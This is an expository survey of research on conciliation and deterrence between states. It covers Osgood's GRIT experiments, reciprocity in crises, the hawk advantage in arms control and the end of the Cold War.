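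Cooper and Kagel (2022), in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in IRPD Games*, recorded the discussions within two-person teams playing an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma without errors. Teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals, mainly because some of them cooperated first in the hope that their opponents would follow. These teams improvised rather than following a rule, and their behaviour is closer to the first step of GRIT than to copying.

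The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested GRIT itself in a series of prisoner's dilemma experiments. Subjects played 30 rounds against a fixed program that they believed was another person. The program typically cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds, followed the strategy being tested for the next ten, and cooperated in all of the last ten.

*Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) reported an experiment with 32 groups and 32 individuals. The GRIT program included a statement of general intention, truthful announcements of its choices, and some retaliation when a subject took advantage. It produced more cooperation than a program with deceitful announcements, one that cooperated half the time, or tit for tat. But tit for tat sent no messages, so its poorer result may have been due to that rather than to its pattern of play.

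Three further experiments tested other parts of Osgood's plan:

- Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, varied the order of play among 96 subjects. GRIT increased cooperation even when the subjects chose second and could safely exploit a friendly move. A government that withdraws troops before its rival does is in the same exposed position.
- Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, gave some of their 48 subjects a handwritten note. A note that promised to cooperate worked better than one that promised to cooperate if the subject did, though either was better than no note.
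- Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, sorted 87 subjects into cooperative and competitive types. Both types responded cooperatively to GRIT, but neither did so to tit for tat or to unconditional cooperation.

These results support announcing a conciliatory plan and then sticking to it. How long the effect lasts is less clear. In the 1978 experiment, GRIT's advantage disappeared near the end, when all the programs were cooperating steadily, but in the 1979 experiment it persisted. The subjects also had no history with their opponent and stood to lose only points in a game, so a defence minister who has lived through an invasion may need more than ten rounds of cooperation before trusting an opponent.

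Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory experiments and studies of how states behave. He concluded that general reciprocity usually works if a state also makes unilateral gestures to break out of mutual hostility. GRIT includes such gestures, but tit for tat has none after the first round.

### Bullying, appeasing and reciprocating in crises

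Leng and Wheeler (1979), in *Influence Strategies, Success, and War*, looked for these patterns in 20 serious twentieth-century disputes. They examined each attempt by one state to influence the other and sorted the states' overall behaviour into four strategies. A bullying state answers refusal with harsher threats, and an appeasing state answers it with larger concessions. A state using trial and error repeats whatever worked last time and changes whatever failed. A reciprocating state responds in kind and occasionally offers a concession to see if the rival will return it.

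Reciprocating was the best way to avoid both a diplomatic defeat and a war, especially against a bully. Leng and Wheeler thought this was partly because it lets the other side save face. A government that has just made threats in public can more easily accept an exchange of concessions than a demand to back down.

Leng later extended the research to forty crises between 1816 and 1980. In *Influence Strategies*, a chapter of his 1993 book on these crises, he described the advice he was testing from classical realists, who tell a state to demonstrate its power within the limits of what its forces can do, and from theorists of crisis bargaining, who add techniques for showing resolve. In his sample, states that reciprocated were more successful at reaching peaceful outcomes than states that followed the other strategies.

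Leng (1993), in *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining*, found that states in a crisis were more likely to succeed when they showed resolve first and held back any friendly initiative until afterwards. Successful states also combined threats with inducements and stated their intentions openly. Osgood's GRIT, by contrast, begins with a concession. The two approaches may not conflict, because GRIT is a plan for easing a long rivalry, whereas Leng studied states already in a crisis. But a government that opened with a concession in the middle of a crisis would be going against the best evidence available on crises.

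The main weakness of this research is that states chose their own strategies. Leng found that reciprocators tended to be democracies that were defending the status quo, or that had already changed it in their favour by a sudden move. Such states may have had easier opponents. Suppose that easy opponents settle peacefully 90% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time, regardless of the strategy used against them. If eight in ten reciprocators but only three in ten bullies face easy opponents, reciprocators will succeed 78% of the time and bullies 48%. Reciprocating would then look far better than bullying even though the choice of strategy made no difference.

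Leng and Wheeler's finding that reciprocity did especially well against bullies counts against this explanation, since bullies are presumably not easy opponents. But 20 disputes leave very few of each pairing of strategies to compare. Labelling strategies after the event is also a problem, because the label can depend on how the rival behaved. A state that returns a rival's early concession looks like a reciprocator, but the same state may escalate and look like a bully if the rival keeps refusing. Some states might therefore have been labelled reciprocators partly because their disputes were going well.

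### Firm but flexible deterrence

Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, studied 58 cases in which a state tried to protect another country from a threatened attack. He used probit analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how several factors affected the chance that the attacker would hold off. Deterrence was more likely to succeed when the defender's forces could deny the attacker a quick victory, when the defender matched the attacker's military moves without going beyond them, and when it combined firmness in negotiations with some willingness to compromise.

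Another of Huth's results gives some support to both of Jervis's models. Deterrence was more likely to fail if the defender had backed down in an earlier confrontation with the same attacker, but also if it had been intransigent in one, even when it had won by humiliating the attacker.

Researchers have argued about these cases ever since. Lebow and Stein's objection to Huth and Russett's earlier list also applies here, because a reciprocating defender will seem very effective against a state that never meant to attack. James Fearon, who used the same 58 cases in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, argued that attackers consider visible strengths such as alliances before they start a crisis, so the attackers in such a sample are those that these strengths failed to discourage. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, included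 this kind of calculation in their statistical model. They found that nuclear weapons, trade, types of government and the balance of forces all influenced the decisions, and many of their findings contradicted earlier ones. Huth's advice to be firm but flexible is plausible, but its measured effect depends a good deal on which cases researchers include and how they model the attacker's choice.

### Three great powers over forty years

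Crises are only a small part of most rivalries. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman (1990) studied relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. They used three sets of event data, in which coders scored reports of what governments said and did for cooperation or hostility. They analysed the scores with vector autoregression, which predicts each country's behaviour from its own past behaviour and that of the others. If American conduct last month improves a prediction of Soviet conduct this month that already accounts for past Soviet conduct, that is evidence that the Soviet Union was responding to the United States.

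They found reciprocity among all three countries. Relations improved in a pattern they described as "two steps forward, one step back". A follow-up article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (Goldstein and Freeman 1991), described the three countries' behaviour as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine, meaning that a government often repeated what it had done the month before. The links between the three pairs of countries were also uneven.

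Routine helps explain why a single gesture may seem to fail. Suppose two governments each return 40% of any extra cooperation they receive. A gesture worth 10 brings back 4, the first government answers with 1.6, and the exchange soon fades. If the first government repeats the gesture every month, though, it will keep getting at least 4 in return each time, which may be worthwhile if it gives up little with each gesture. *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (Goldstein 1995) used the earlier results to build a formal model of American relations with China, in which even partial reciprocity was surprisingly effective at letting cooperation emerge. This supports Osgood's rule that a government should keep making gestures for some time without waiting for a full response.

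But timing is imperfect evidence of cause. Two governments may both become friendlier because of an outside event, such as a change in the threat from a common enemy, and the one that reacts more slowly will appear to be reciprocating. Public reports also leave out secret diplomacy. Nixon's visit to China in February 1972 was one of six initiatives that Goldstein and Freeman examined closely, and Kissinger had gone to Beijing in secret to arrange it. The evidence also comes from only three countries in one long rivalry, which is a narrow basis for a general rule.

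### Kennedy's initiative of 1963

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days later. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments had agreed on a hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

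Amitai Etzioni called this sequence the Kennedy experiment and considered it a short but successful trial of the approach Osgood had recommended. He thought it stalled that autumn because it had worked too well. The Soviets began to offer their own initiatives, so Washington had to respond or spoil the new mood, and risked losing control of the process. West Germany objected increasingly strongly, and American officials worried that public hopes were too high with an election approaching.

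The evidence that Kennedy's speech caused the improvement is weak. Moscow had accepted the idea of a hotline in April, two months before the speech. Kennedy used the speech to announce test-ban talks that the governments had already arranged. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, so he had other reasons to want better relations with Washington. Giving up bombers was a small sacrifice for him because he preferred missiles.

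Kennedy was not following Osgood's plan either. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later said he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards, and that Kennedy had no series of initiatives in mind. The test moratorium was also conditional on Soviet behaviour, which makes it closer to the opening move of tit for tat. The episode is better evidence that a public gesture can speed up agreements both sides already want than that it can change a hostile government's mind.

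### From games to crises

In Axelrod's tournaments, each player could see whether the other had cooperated, but governments have to work out what a rival did, who ordered it and how serious it was. In October 1962, Kennedy decided not to attack the Soviet missile crew that had shot down an American plane over Cuba, although his advisers had planned to retaliate. Strict tit for tat would have meant bombing Soviet soldiers for an act that Moscow had not approved.

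Biased judgement can do more damage than occasional mistakes. Suppose two governments each see the other's hostile acts as 25% worse than they are, and each matches what it sees. An act with a severity of 100 then brings a reply of 125, then 156, then 195, although both governments believe they are only matching the other's acts. If each responded with less than 80% of what it saw, the exchange would die out. A government in a spiral may therefore have to retaliate less than it thinks is fair, and explain why so that its rival does not mistake restraint for weakness.

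Unequal power creates a different problem, because tit for tat relies on retaliation that hurts. In the standard game, a player who defects gains 2 points and then loses 3 when the other retaliates. If a weak state's retaliation took only 1 point from a strong state, the strong state could defect every other round and average 3.5, more than the 3 it would get from steady cooperation. The weak state would need an ally, or some other way to make its retaliation hurt more, for tit for tat to protect it much.

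Strength also seems to affect how a rival treats restraint. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first three moves in 300 crises between 1963 and 2019. When a challenger began a crisis without violence, the defender was more likely to avoid violence too if the challenger had high military spending or many allies. A challenger with these advantages can show restraint without seeming weak. There were exceptions, as when Turkey shot down a Russian jet that had briefly entered its airspace in 2015. Greater strength did not clearly help when the defender was the one showing restraint, and the data confirmed only five of the researchers' 18 hypotheses. The researchers also counted any act short of violence as restraint, so an American accusation in 2002 that North Korea was seeking nuclear weapons technology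 falls into the same category as a peace offer.

Beardsley and colleagues found that states were more likely to answer restraint with restraint, and escalation with escalation, when the stakes were low. Tit for tat has a similar limitation, because it retaliates only in the next round. Alternating between defection and cooperation against a tit-for-tat player earns 2 points more than steady cooperation in one round and 3 fewer in the next, so a player does better by alternating if they value the next round at less than two thirds of the present one. In Axelrod's second tournament, a match had only about a one in 290 chance of ending after each move, so the next round was almost certain. Leaders who expect to lose office within the month, like the Argentine generals in 1982, have much less reason to care about the other side's next move.

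## Why conciliation costs leaders at home and why hawks find it easier

A leader who follows Osgood's plan has to keep making friendly moves even if the rival has not yet responded, and may face an election before it does. If the rival takes advantage, voters can see both the concession and what followed. Needless toughness is much harder to recognise, because the rival's hostile reply seems to justify it and nobody sees the calmer relationship that restraint might have produced.

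Politicians still use Chamberlain's name as an insult, but few people could name the ministers who ordered Britain's extra battleships in 1909. In the 1960 American election, Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States turned out to be ahead, but his government expanded its missile force anyway, and this did him little political harm.

Uneven blame can make a leader tougher than the evidence justifies. In the earlier example, a needless threat did the country 40 units of harm and a failed concession did 60, so firmness was the better choice only if the adversary had more than a 40% chance of being greedy. Suppose voters blame the leader for all the harm from failed concessions but only a quarter of the harm from needless threats. The leader then faces 10 units of blame for a needless threat and 60 for a failed concession, so firmness is safer for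 the leader whenever the chance of greed is above 10 in 70, or about 14%. If the chance is 27%, the leader does better by making threats even though conciliation would be better for the country.

Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, cites studies in which leaders who seemed to cooperate too much with a rival suffered politically at home. He also cites research suggesting that dovish leaders may wait until they are comfortably ahead in the polls before trying diplomacy. Approval of Carter's policy towards Moscow fell as he sought cooperation, and he came to see the negotiations as a political liability. By contrast, approval of Reagan's policy towards Moscow rose when he turned to negotiation.

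### Why a hawk's proposal persuades voters

In this research, a hawk is a leader who favours coercion and confrontation, and a dove is one who favours cooperation and compromise. Leaders with a reputation for toughness win support at home for conciliation more easily than other leaders, which is known as the hawk advantage. The economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi gave a formal account of it in 1998 in "When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?"

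Voters can't easily judge whether a rival is ready to make peace, because they lack the intelligence reports and expert advice that leaders have. But they know roughly what each leader has always wanted. A dove might propose an agreement with almost any rival, so voters learn little about this rival from the proposal. A hawk dislikes such agreements and would presumably propose one only with strong evidence that the rival was ready.

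Suppose voters think there is a 50% chance that a rival is reliable, meaning that it would keep an agreement. In this invented example, a dove would propose an agreement to 90% of reliable rivals and 60% of unreliable ones, while a hawk would propose one to 40% of reliable rivals and 4% of unreliable ones. Voters should therefore raise their estimate to 60% if a dove makes the proposal and to about 91% if a hawk does. If they want to be at least 70% sure that the rival is reliable, they will support the hawk's proposal and reject the dove's, even though the agreement is the same.

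*The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two states that don't know each other's preferences and try to learn over two periods whether they can cooperate. One of them has to take a risk before knowing how the other will respond. Schultz also notes that a hawkish party moves towards the political centre when it pursues diplomacy, which may win it votes. A dovish party has an incentive to act tough, because doing so can protect it from the charge of weakness.

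How long cooperation lasts depends partly on who takes office next. A dove will usually want to keep an agreement made by a moderate hawk, but a hawk may want to cancel one made by a dove, as Trump did when he left Obama's nuclear deal with Iran. Presidents have also abandoned agreements made by hawks. George W. Bush withdrew from the missile defence treaty that Nixon had signed, and Trump withdrew from Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

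Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the argument in a series of survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* and found that hawks were better placed than doves to begin reconciling with a foreign enemy. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and were more likely to see a hawk who did so as a moderate. The advantage held whether the overture succeeded or failed, so a reputation for toughness seems to protect a leader from some of the blame for a failed concession.

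Survey respondents read about a policy before they judge it, though, while real voters may hardly notice it. In a Pew Research Center survey just before the Senate voted on a nuclear treaty with Russia in December 2010, 83% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it. Hawks also can't use their advantage indefinitely, because if they conciliated rivals as often as doves did, voters would have no reason to treat a hawk's proposal differently from a dove's.

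### What doves pay for a treaty

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that a dove can often get the same agreement as a hawk but has to give up more to get it. They studied arms control treaties, which need the votes of two thirds of the US Senate.

In Kreps and colleagues' model, a sufficiently dovish president would like to cut arms whether or not the rival does the same, so most senators can't infer from the president's support that a treaty is safe. A few senators specialise in defence and know as much as the president. If such a specialist is more hawkish than the senator whose vote decides the outcome, the specialist may refuse to endorse even a safe treaty without a concession, usually extra military spending in an area the treaty doesn't cover. They call this concession the ratification premium.

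In the model, a bought endorsement can still persuade other senators, because the specialist would charge more to endorse an unsafe treaty. Suppose the price is $20 billion for a safe treaty and $60 billion for an unsafe one. If the president gets the endorsement for $20 billion, other senators can conclude that the treaty is safe. But they have to know roughly what the specialist would have charged for an unsafe treaty, which may be unrealistic.

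Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of agreements on long-range nuclear weapons: SALT I and SALT II from the Cold War, and SORT and New START from after it. In each pair, a Republican president signed one agreement and a Democrat signed the other.

| Agreement | President | What he offered for support | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SALT I (1972)** | Nixon | Money for submarines and bombers, most of which he wanted anyway | 88–2 |
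| **SALT II (1979)** | Carter | An increase of about 4% in defence spending | Withdrawn after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| **SORT (2002)** | Bush | Almost nothing | No votes against |
| **New START (2010)** | Obama | About $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons | 71–26 |

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, compared with 1,700 to 2,200 under SORT. But New START counted each bomber as a single warhead, so by some counts SORT made the deeper cuts. Obama's officials expected an easy vote. When he sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion for modernisation. He added $4.1 billion in November, after the Republicans made large gains in the midterm elections.

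Much of this was meant to win over Jon Kyl, the Republican senator whom his colleagues trusted on the subject. Officials had at least thirty exchanges with him, but he came out against the treaty that month. Bob Corker, another conservative Republican, endorsed it. Obama also held the vote after the midterms but before the new Congress took office. According to *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019), this gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support him.

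Some of the opposition closely fit the logic of the hawk advantage. Senator Jeff Sessions argued that a president who believed in abolishing nuclear weapons would not be an effective negotiator. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy for Obama, thought that Obama could not ask senators to trust him, as Bush could have.

The comparison with Bush doesn't isolate the effect of a president's reputation, though, because other things had changed. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and the inspection rules that SORT relied on had expired, so New START needed new ones, which senators could dispute. The parties had also grown further apart. In 1963, 76% of the Republicans who voted supported Kennedy's test ban treaty, but in 1999 only 7% supported a broader test ban that Clinton had signed. Perhaps most Democrats will vote for arms control whoever proposes it, while many Republicans will do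 so only for a Republican president. That would give hawks an advantage even if no senator inferred anything from the president's reputation. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that partisanship and hawkishness are hard to tell apart in practice.

The premium could also undo some of the reassurance a treaty is meant to provide, because the rival sees a new build-up along with the cuts. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending Carter and Obama offered, but a rival more worried about attack might well have.

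### Nixon and China

Nixon had built his early career on anticommunism. In July 1971 he announced that he would visit China, which the United States did not recognise, and he went the following February. John Ashbrook, a conservative congressman from Ohio, ran against him in the Republican primaries, partly in protest at the trip, and won only about a tenth of the vote in New Hampshire.

Nixon's reputation probably helped, but conservatives may have stayed with him simply because those who disliked his diplomacy were unlikely to prefer a Democrat's. In May 1972, when Nixon was about to sign SALT I, Kissinger's deputy Alexander Haig predicted trouble from the Republican right but added that in practice "they have nowhere else to go".

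The timing was also unusually good. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969, and Mao wanted a counterweight to Moscow. Earlier presidents had no such willing partner in Beijing, so a hawk's making the trip doesn't show that a dove would have failed. Many Democrats had already called for better relations with China. Kreps and colleagues think that Hubert Humphrey, whom Nixon defeated in 1968, could have gone to China too, but with more political damage.

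Nixon also left the harder step, establishing full diplomatic relations with Beijing, to a dove. Carter took that step in January 1979 and ended official relations with Taiwan. Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act, which gave Taiwan stronger assurances than Carter had proposed and provided for continued arms sales. This looks rather like a ratification premium, because Carter got his policy but had to accept a firmer commitment to Taiwan.

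### Do hawks conciliate often enough?

Hawks rarely propose agreements, so voters find it persuasive when they do. In the earlier example, the hawk approached only 40% of reliable rivals. If voters insist on being 70% sure that a rival is reliable, they still do better with a hawk, because they would reject every proposal from a dove. But if 55% is enough for them, a dove would reach agreements with 90% of reliable rivals and 60% of unreliable ones. An easily persuaded public therefore gets more agreements of both kinds.

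Arms control agreements give some idea of how often hawks and doves conciliate. Kreps and colleagues list fifteen major agreements between Washington and Moscow from 1963 to 2010, nine signed by Republican presidents and six by Democrats. Republicans held the presidency for about 28 of those years and Democrats for about 20, so each party signed about one agreement every three years. The Senate eventually approved all nine of the Republicans' agreements and four of the Democrats' six. Party is only a rough guide to who is a hawk, but American hawks don't seem to have been especially reluctant to sign.

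Doves have made major breakthroughs too. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland in 1970 that accepted the borders drawn after the Second World War. In April 1972 the opposition called a vote in parliament to replace him and fell two votes short. He won an election that November.

Joe Clare's *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* (2014) offers one reason why doves can succeed. A rival has an incentive to concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, because the dove's replacement would be harder to deal with. East Germany went beyond concessions. Its foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, later said his service had paid an opposition member to help Brandt survive the 1972 vote.

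Goldfien argues that the hawk advantage depends on elections. An autocrat doesn't need to persuade voters, so a dovish autocrat is free to act on his preferences. He may still have to satisfy generals or party officials, but they usually know a good deal about foreign affairs, so they rely less on the leader's reputation. Goldfien therefore expects hawks to make peace more easily in democracies and doves in autocracies.

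One of his two cases is the peace between Egypt and Israel. Menachem Begin had once led the Irgun, an armed underground group, and many Israelis reasoned that if even he would give up the Sinai, there must be no alternative. Just before Israel's parliament voted on the Camp David accords, 75% of the public supported them. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had much less need to persuade anyone. Security men broke up student protests against his trip to Jerusalem, and he carried on when his foreign ministers resigned.

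Goldfien's other case, Reagan and Gorbachev, is also a success that pairs a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove, so the two cases can't show how often other pairings succeed. Brandt is an exception to the pattern, though Goldfien claims only a tendency. Calling Sadat a dove is debatable, since he started the 1973 war. His assassination also shows that making peace can be dangerous even for a leader who doesn't have to face voters.

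### Does a rival trust a hawk's overture?

The same reputation that reassures a hawk's own citizens may make the other side suspect a trick. Mattes and Weeks had studied how people judge their own leaders, and in 2021 they tested how Americans would react to a foreign one. Their two experiments, with 2,186 and 2,389 respondents, described a tense rivalry in the Arctic in 2027. A fictional Russian president closed some of his military bases there and said he hoped to find common ground. He had a reputation for favouring military solutions in some versions and diplomacy in others. The researchers asked respondents whether the United States should close bases in return.

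| Stronger side in the Arctic | Russian bases closed | Support for closing American bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | 1 of 9 | 18% | Under 3 points, possibly by chance |
| Russia | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

After the small gesture, respondents were 31 percentage points more likely to think that the dove wanted peace than that the hawk did, whichever side was stronger. The researchers expected a larger gesture to narrow this gap, but it did not clearly do so in either experiment. A hawk who wants to reassure a rival may therefore have to make large concessions, and could still inspire less trust than a dove.

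Believing the Russian leader was sincere made little difference, because Russia was still stronger after one base closed. The vulnerable country in the stag hunt had a similar problem.

Rivals have still sometimes preferred to deal with hawks. Mao told Nixon he liked rightists because they could do what the left only talked about. According to Kissinger, Sadat thought a strong Israeli leader would make peace and an affable one would not. Both men cared about whether the other leader could get an agreement accepted at home. The Arctic experiments were a weak test of this, because respondents read that Russia was not a democracy and so had little reason to wonder whether its president could win support at home. Russians judging an American president's offer might worry more about whether the Senate would approve it.

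## Whether strength or reassurance ended the Cold War

In 1981 the United States and the Soviet Union were arming against each other and hardly negotiating. Ten years later the Soviet army was leaving Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union was breaking up. Supporters of firmness and supporters of conciliation have both cited this outcome as proof that they were right.

The deterrence model predicts that Soviet leaders would push forward while the United States looked weak, pull back once it rearmed, and treat any softening in Washington as a chance to demand more. The spiral model predicts that American rearmament would make Soviet leaders more frightened and hostile, and that relations would improve only when one side persuaded the other that it meant no harm.

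American policy changed in the middle of the period, but Ronald Reagan went on arming after he began to speak more gently. Moscow therefore received threats and reassurance together for several years, which makes it harder to tell from the policy change whether strength or reassurance ended the Cold War.

### The buildup and the war scare

Reagan accelerated the rise in military spending that Carter had begun. International School History's *John Lewis Gaddis on Reagan and Gorbachev* puts the Pentagon's 1985 budget at almost twice its 1980 level. Prices rose by about 30% over those years, so the real increase was closer to 50%. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and two weeks later he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. He presented it as a way to make such missiles useless, but Soviet planners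 could also see it as preparation for a first strike, after which a shield would have to stop only the few Soviet missiles that survived.

That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Since 1981 the KGB had been telling its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. One of these officers, Oleg Gordievsky, was spying for Britain and reported that the exercise had alarmed Moscow. Some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert.

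Historians disagree about how close this came to war. An American intelligence estimate of 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent conflict. A 1990 review for the president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, judged the alert much more serious and concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". Among later sceptics, Mark Kramer found no sign in Politburo records that the leadership had discussed the exercise, and Simon Miles argued from Warsaw Pact archives that the Soviet side knew it was only an exercise. There is much better evidence that Soviet leaders feared the United States in general than that they expected an attack that week.

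Reagan concluded, as a spiral theorist would, that the Soviets needed reassurance. He wrote in his diary on 18 November that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that he ought to tell them nobody intended it. On 16 January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech in which he imagined an ordinary Soviet couple meeting an American one and discovering how much they had in common. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued that the war scare had caused this change. But Reagan had met the Soviet ambassador privately in February 1983, his official strategy already included negotiation, and 1984 was an election year. The scare may have hastened a change he was already inclined to make.

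The speech had little immediate effect. Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on medium-range missiles in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany, and the Soviet Union boycotted the Los Angeles Olympics in 1984. It agreed to new arms talks only in January 1985.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. That August he stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Washington declined, and he resumed testing in February 1987. In October 1986 he and Reagan came close to agreeing on enormous nuclear cuts at Reykjavik, but Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

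Gorbachev then stopped insisting that a treaty on medium-range missiles depend on an agreement about SDI. The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's sites. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

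In February 1988 Gorbachev announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and the last ones left a year later. On 7 December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men within two years. He promised to withdraw six tank divisions, 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. The cuts in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union together would total 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft. The troops leaving Eastern Europe included units trained for assault landings and river crossings, which are more useful to an attacker than to a defender.

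In 1989 communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and Gorbachev did not send troops to save them. In October his spokesman joked about a "Sinatra Doctrine", under which each country could do things its own way. In 1990 Moscow agreed to withdraw its troops from Czechoslovakia and Hungary by mid-1991, and from East Germany, where it had more than 300,000, by the end of 1994.

### Did pressure force the retreat?

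People who credit Reagan's strength argue that his military buildup made competing more expensive, and that Soviet leaders retreated because they realised they couldn't afford it.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) report in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that Brezhnev and his two successors held down the growth of Soviet military spending. If the American buildup had driven up Soviet costs, that spending should have accelerated after 1981. Gorbachev reversed his predecessors' policy and planned an increase for 1986–90. He also approved an escalation in Afghanistan to try to win the war. In his first years in power, the Soviet response to American pressure therefore looked more like a spiral than a retreat.

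The Politburo record gives the argument more support. On 4 October 1986, a week before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told his colleagues that they had to prevent another round of the arms race because they would lose it. "We are already at the limit of our capabilities," he said. He was worried about the future cost of competing, which SDI and other advanced American weapons could raise even if Moscow had not yet spent anything in response.

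Still, the timing doesn't fit the deterrence model well. Adjusted for inflation, new funding for the Pentagon fell every year after 1985, and Congress gave SDI less than Reagan wanted. The largest Soviet concessions came between 1988 and 1990, when American pressure was easing. Under the model, Moscow should have treated the easing as an opportunity.

The INF Treaty is better evidence that pressure worked. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel NATO's planned missiles if Moscow scrapped its own. Moscow refused, NATO deployed the missiles, and in 1987 Gorbachev accepted much the same bargain. Without the deployment, NATO would have had no missiles to give up in return.

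The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen disputed this reading in 1991. He argued that the deployment could not explain why Moscow accepted such unequal cuts, and that new ideas about security among Gorbachev's advisers, some of which came from Western supporters of arms control, explained it better. Some of the officials behind the 1981 offer also had little interest in a treaty. According to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, by that November the administration included 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, which had fought Carter's arms control policy. One of them, Richard Perle, openly doubted that treaties would make the world safer. Wittner thinks critics of the arms race later changed the government's policy. NATO's missiles were probably necessary for this bargain, but they had been in place for over a year when Gorbachev took office, and until then they had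 led only to a Soviet walkout from the talks.

### Would decline have been enough?

Brooks and Wohlforth think economic decline explains most of the Soviet retreat. In their view, the economy was falling behind so badly that any Soviet government would have come under heavy pressure to cut its commitments abroad.

The Soviet Union spent an estimated 15–20% of its GDP on defence in the early 1980s, while the United States spent about 6% at the height of Reagan's buildup. Soviet economic growth had been slowing since 1960, and the rate halved between 1975 and 1980. Over the decade before 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy. The gap in technology was even wider and increasingly affected weapons. In 1987, the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made more than 8.6 million.

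A rough calculation shows why slow growth could have mattered more than Reagan's spending. An economy that grows at 2% a year instead of 4% is about 18% smaller after ten years than it would have been. That loss is about as large as the whole Soviet defence budget, whereas an American buildup could at most have raised that budget by some fraction.

Economic strain was already limiting Soviet policy before Gorbachev took power. In 1980–81 Brezhnev's Politburo ruled out invading Poland to suppress the Solidarity movement, partly because it could not bear the cost. Gorbachev first tried to revive the economy without giving up much abroad. The budget deficit rose from 2.4% of GDP in 1986 to 8.8% in 1988, and he made his most radical proposals from that point on. After he announced a cut of 500,000 troops, the Politburo discussed publishing the true defence burden to answer critics at home. Gorbachev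 refused because he thought the cuts would look absurdly small by comparison.

Isolation from the world economy added to the pressure on the Soviet Union. Western companies were forming alliances to share the cost of research and spreading production across many countries, especially in fields such as electronics and aerospace that also mattered for weapons. Western trade restrictions helped keep the Soviet bloc largely out of these arrangements. Soviet leaders legalised foreign investment in 1987, but they understood that the West would relax its restrictions only if Soviet foreign policy changed. The West was therefore offering an inducement as well as a threat, even if few people in Washington thought of it that way.

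Many scholars had credited the retreat to the "new thinkers", the advisers around Gorbachev who wanted Moscow to stop treating the West as an enemy. To test this, Brooks and Wohlforth looked at conservatives, who faced the same economic facts but disliked the new ideas. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, who joined the 1991 coup against Gorbachev, later said the country had lacked the power to oppose the United States and its allies and had needed a way out of the arms race. Igor Belousov, who ran the Military-Industrial Commission, told colleagues they needed a treaty on long-range missiles as they needed "bread and water". Oleg Baklanov, who oversaw the defence industry and opposed Gorbachev's concessions, tried to argue that the military took less than 12% of output, but later conceded that it might have been 15%.

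This is good evidence that the burden was real, but weaker evidence that it determined policy, because officials in a disciplined party may go along with a general secretary they disagree with. Some of the testimony also dates from after the collapse, though conservatives who wanted to blame Gorbachev had a motive to say the country could have carried on. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, English (2002) objected that Brooks and Wohlforth neglected the new thinkers' influence. They replied that he had misunderstood their research design.

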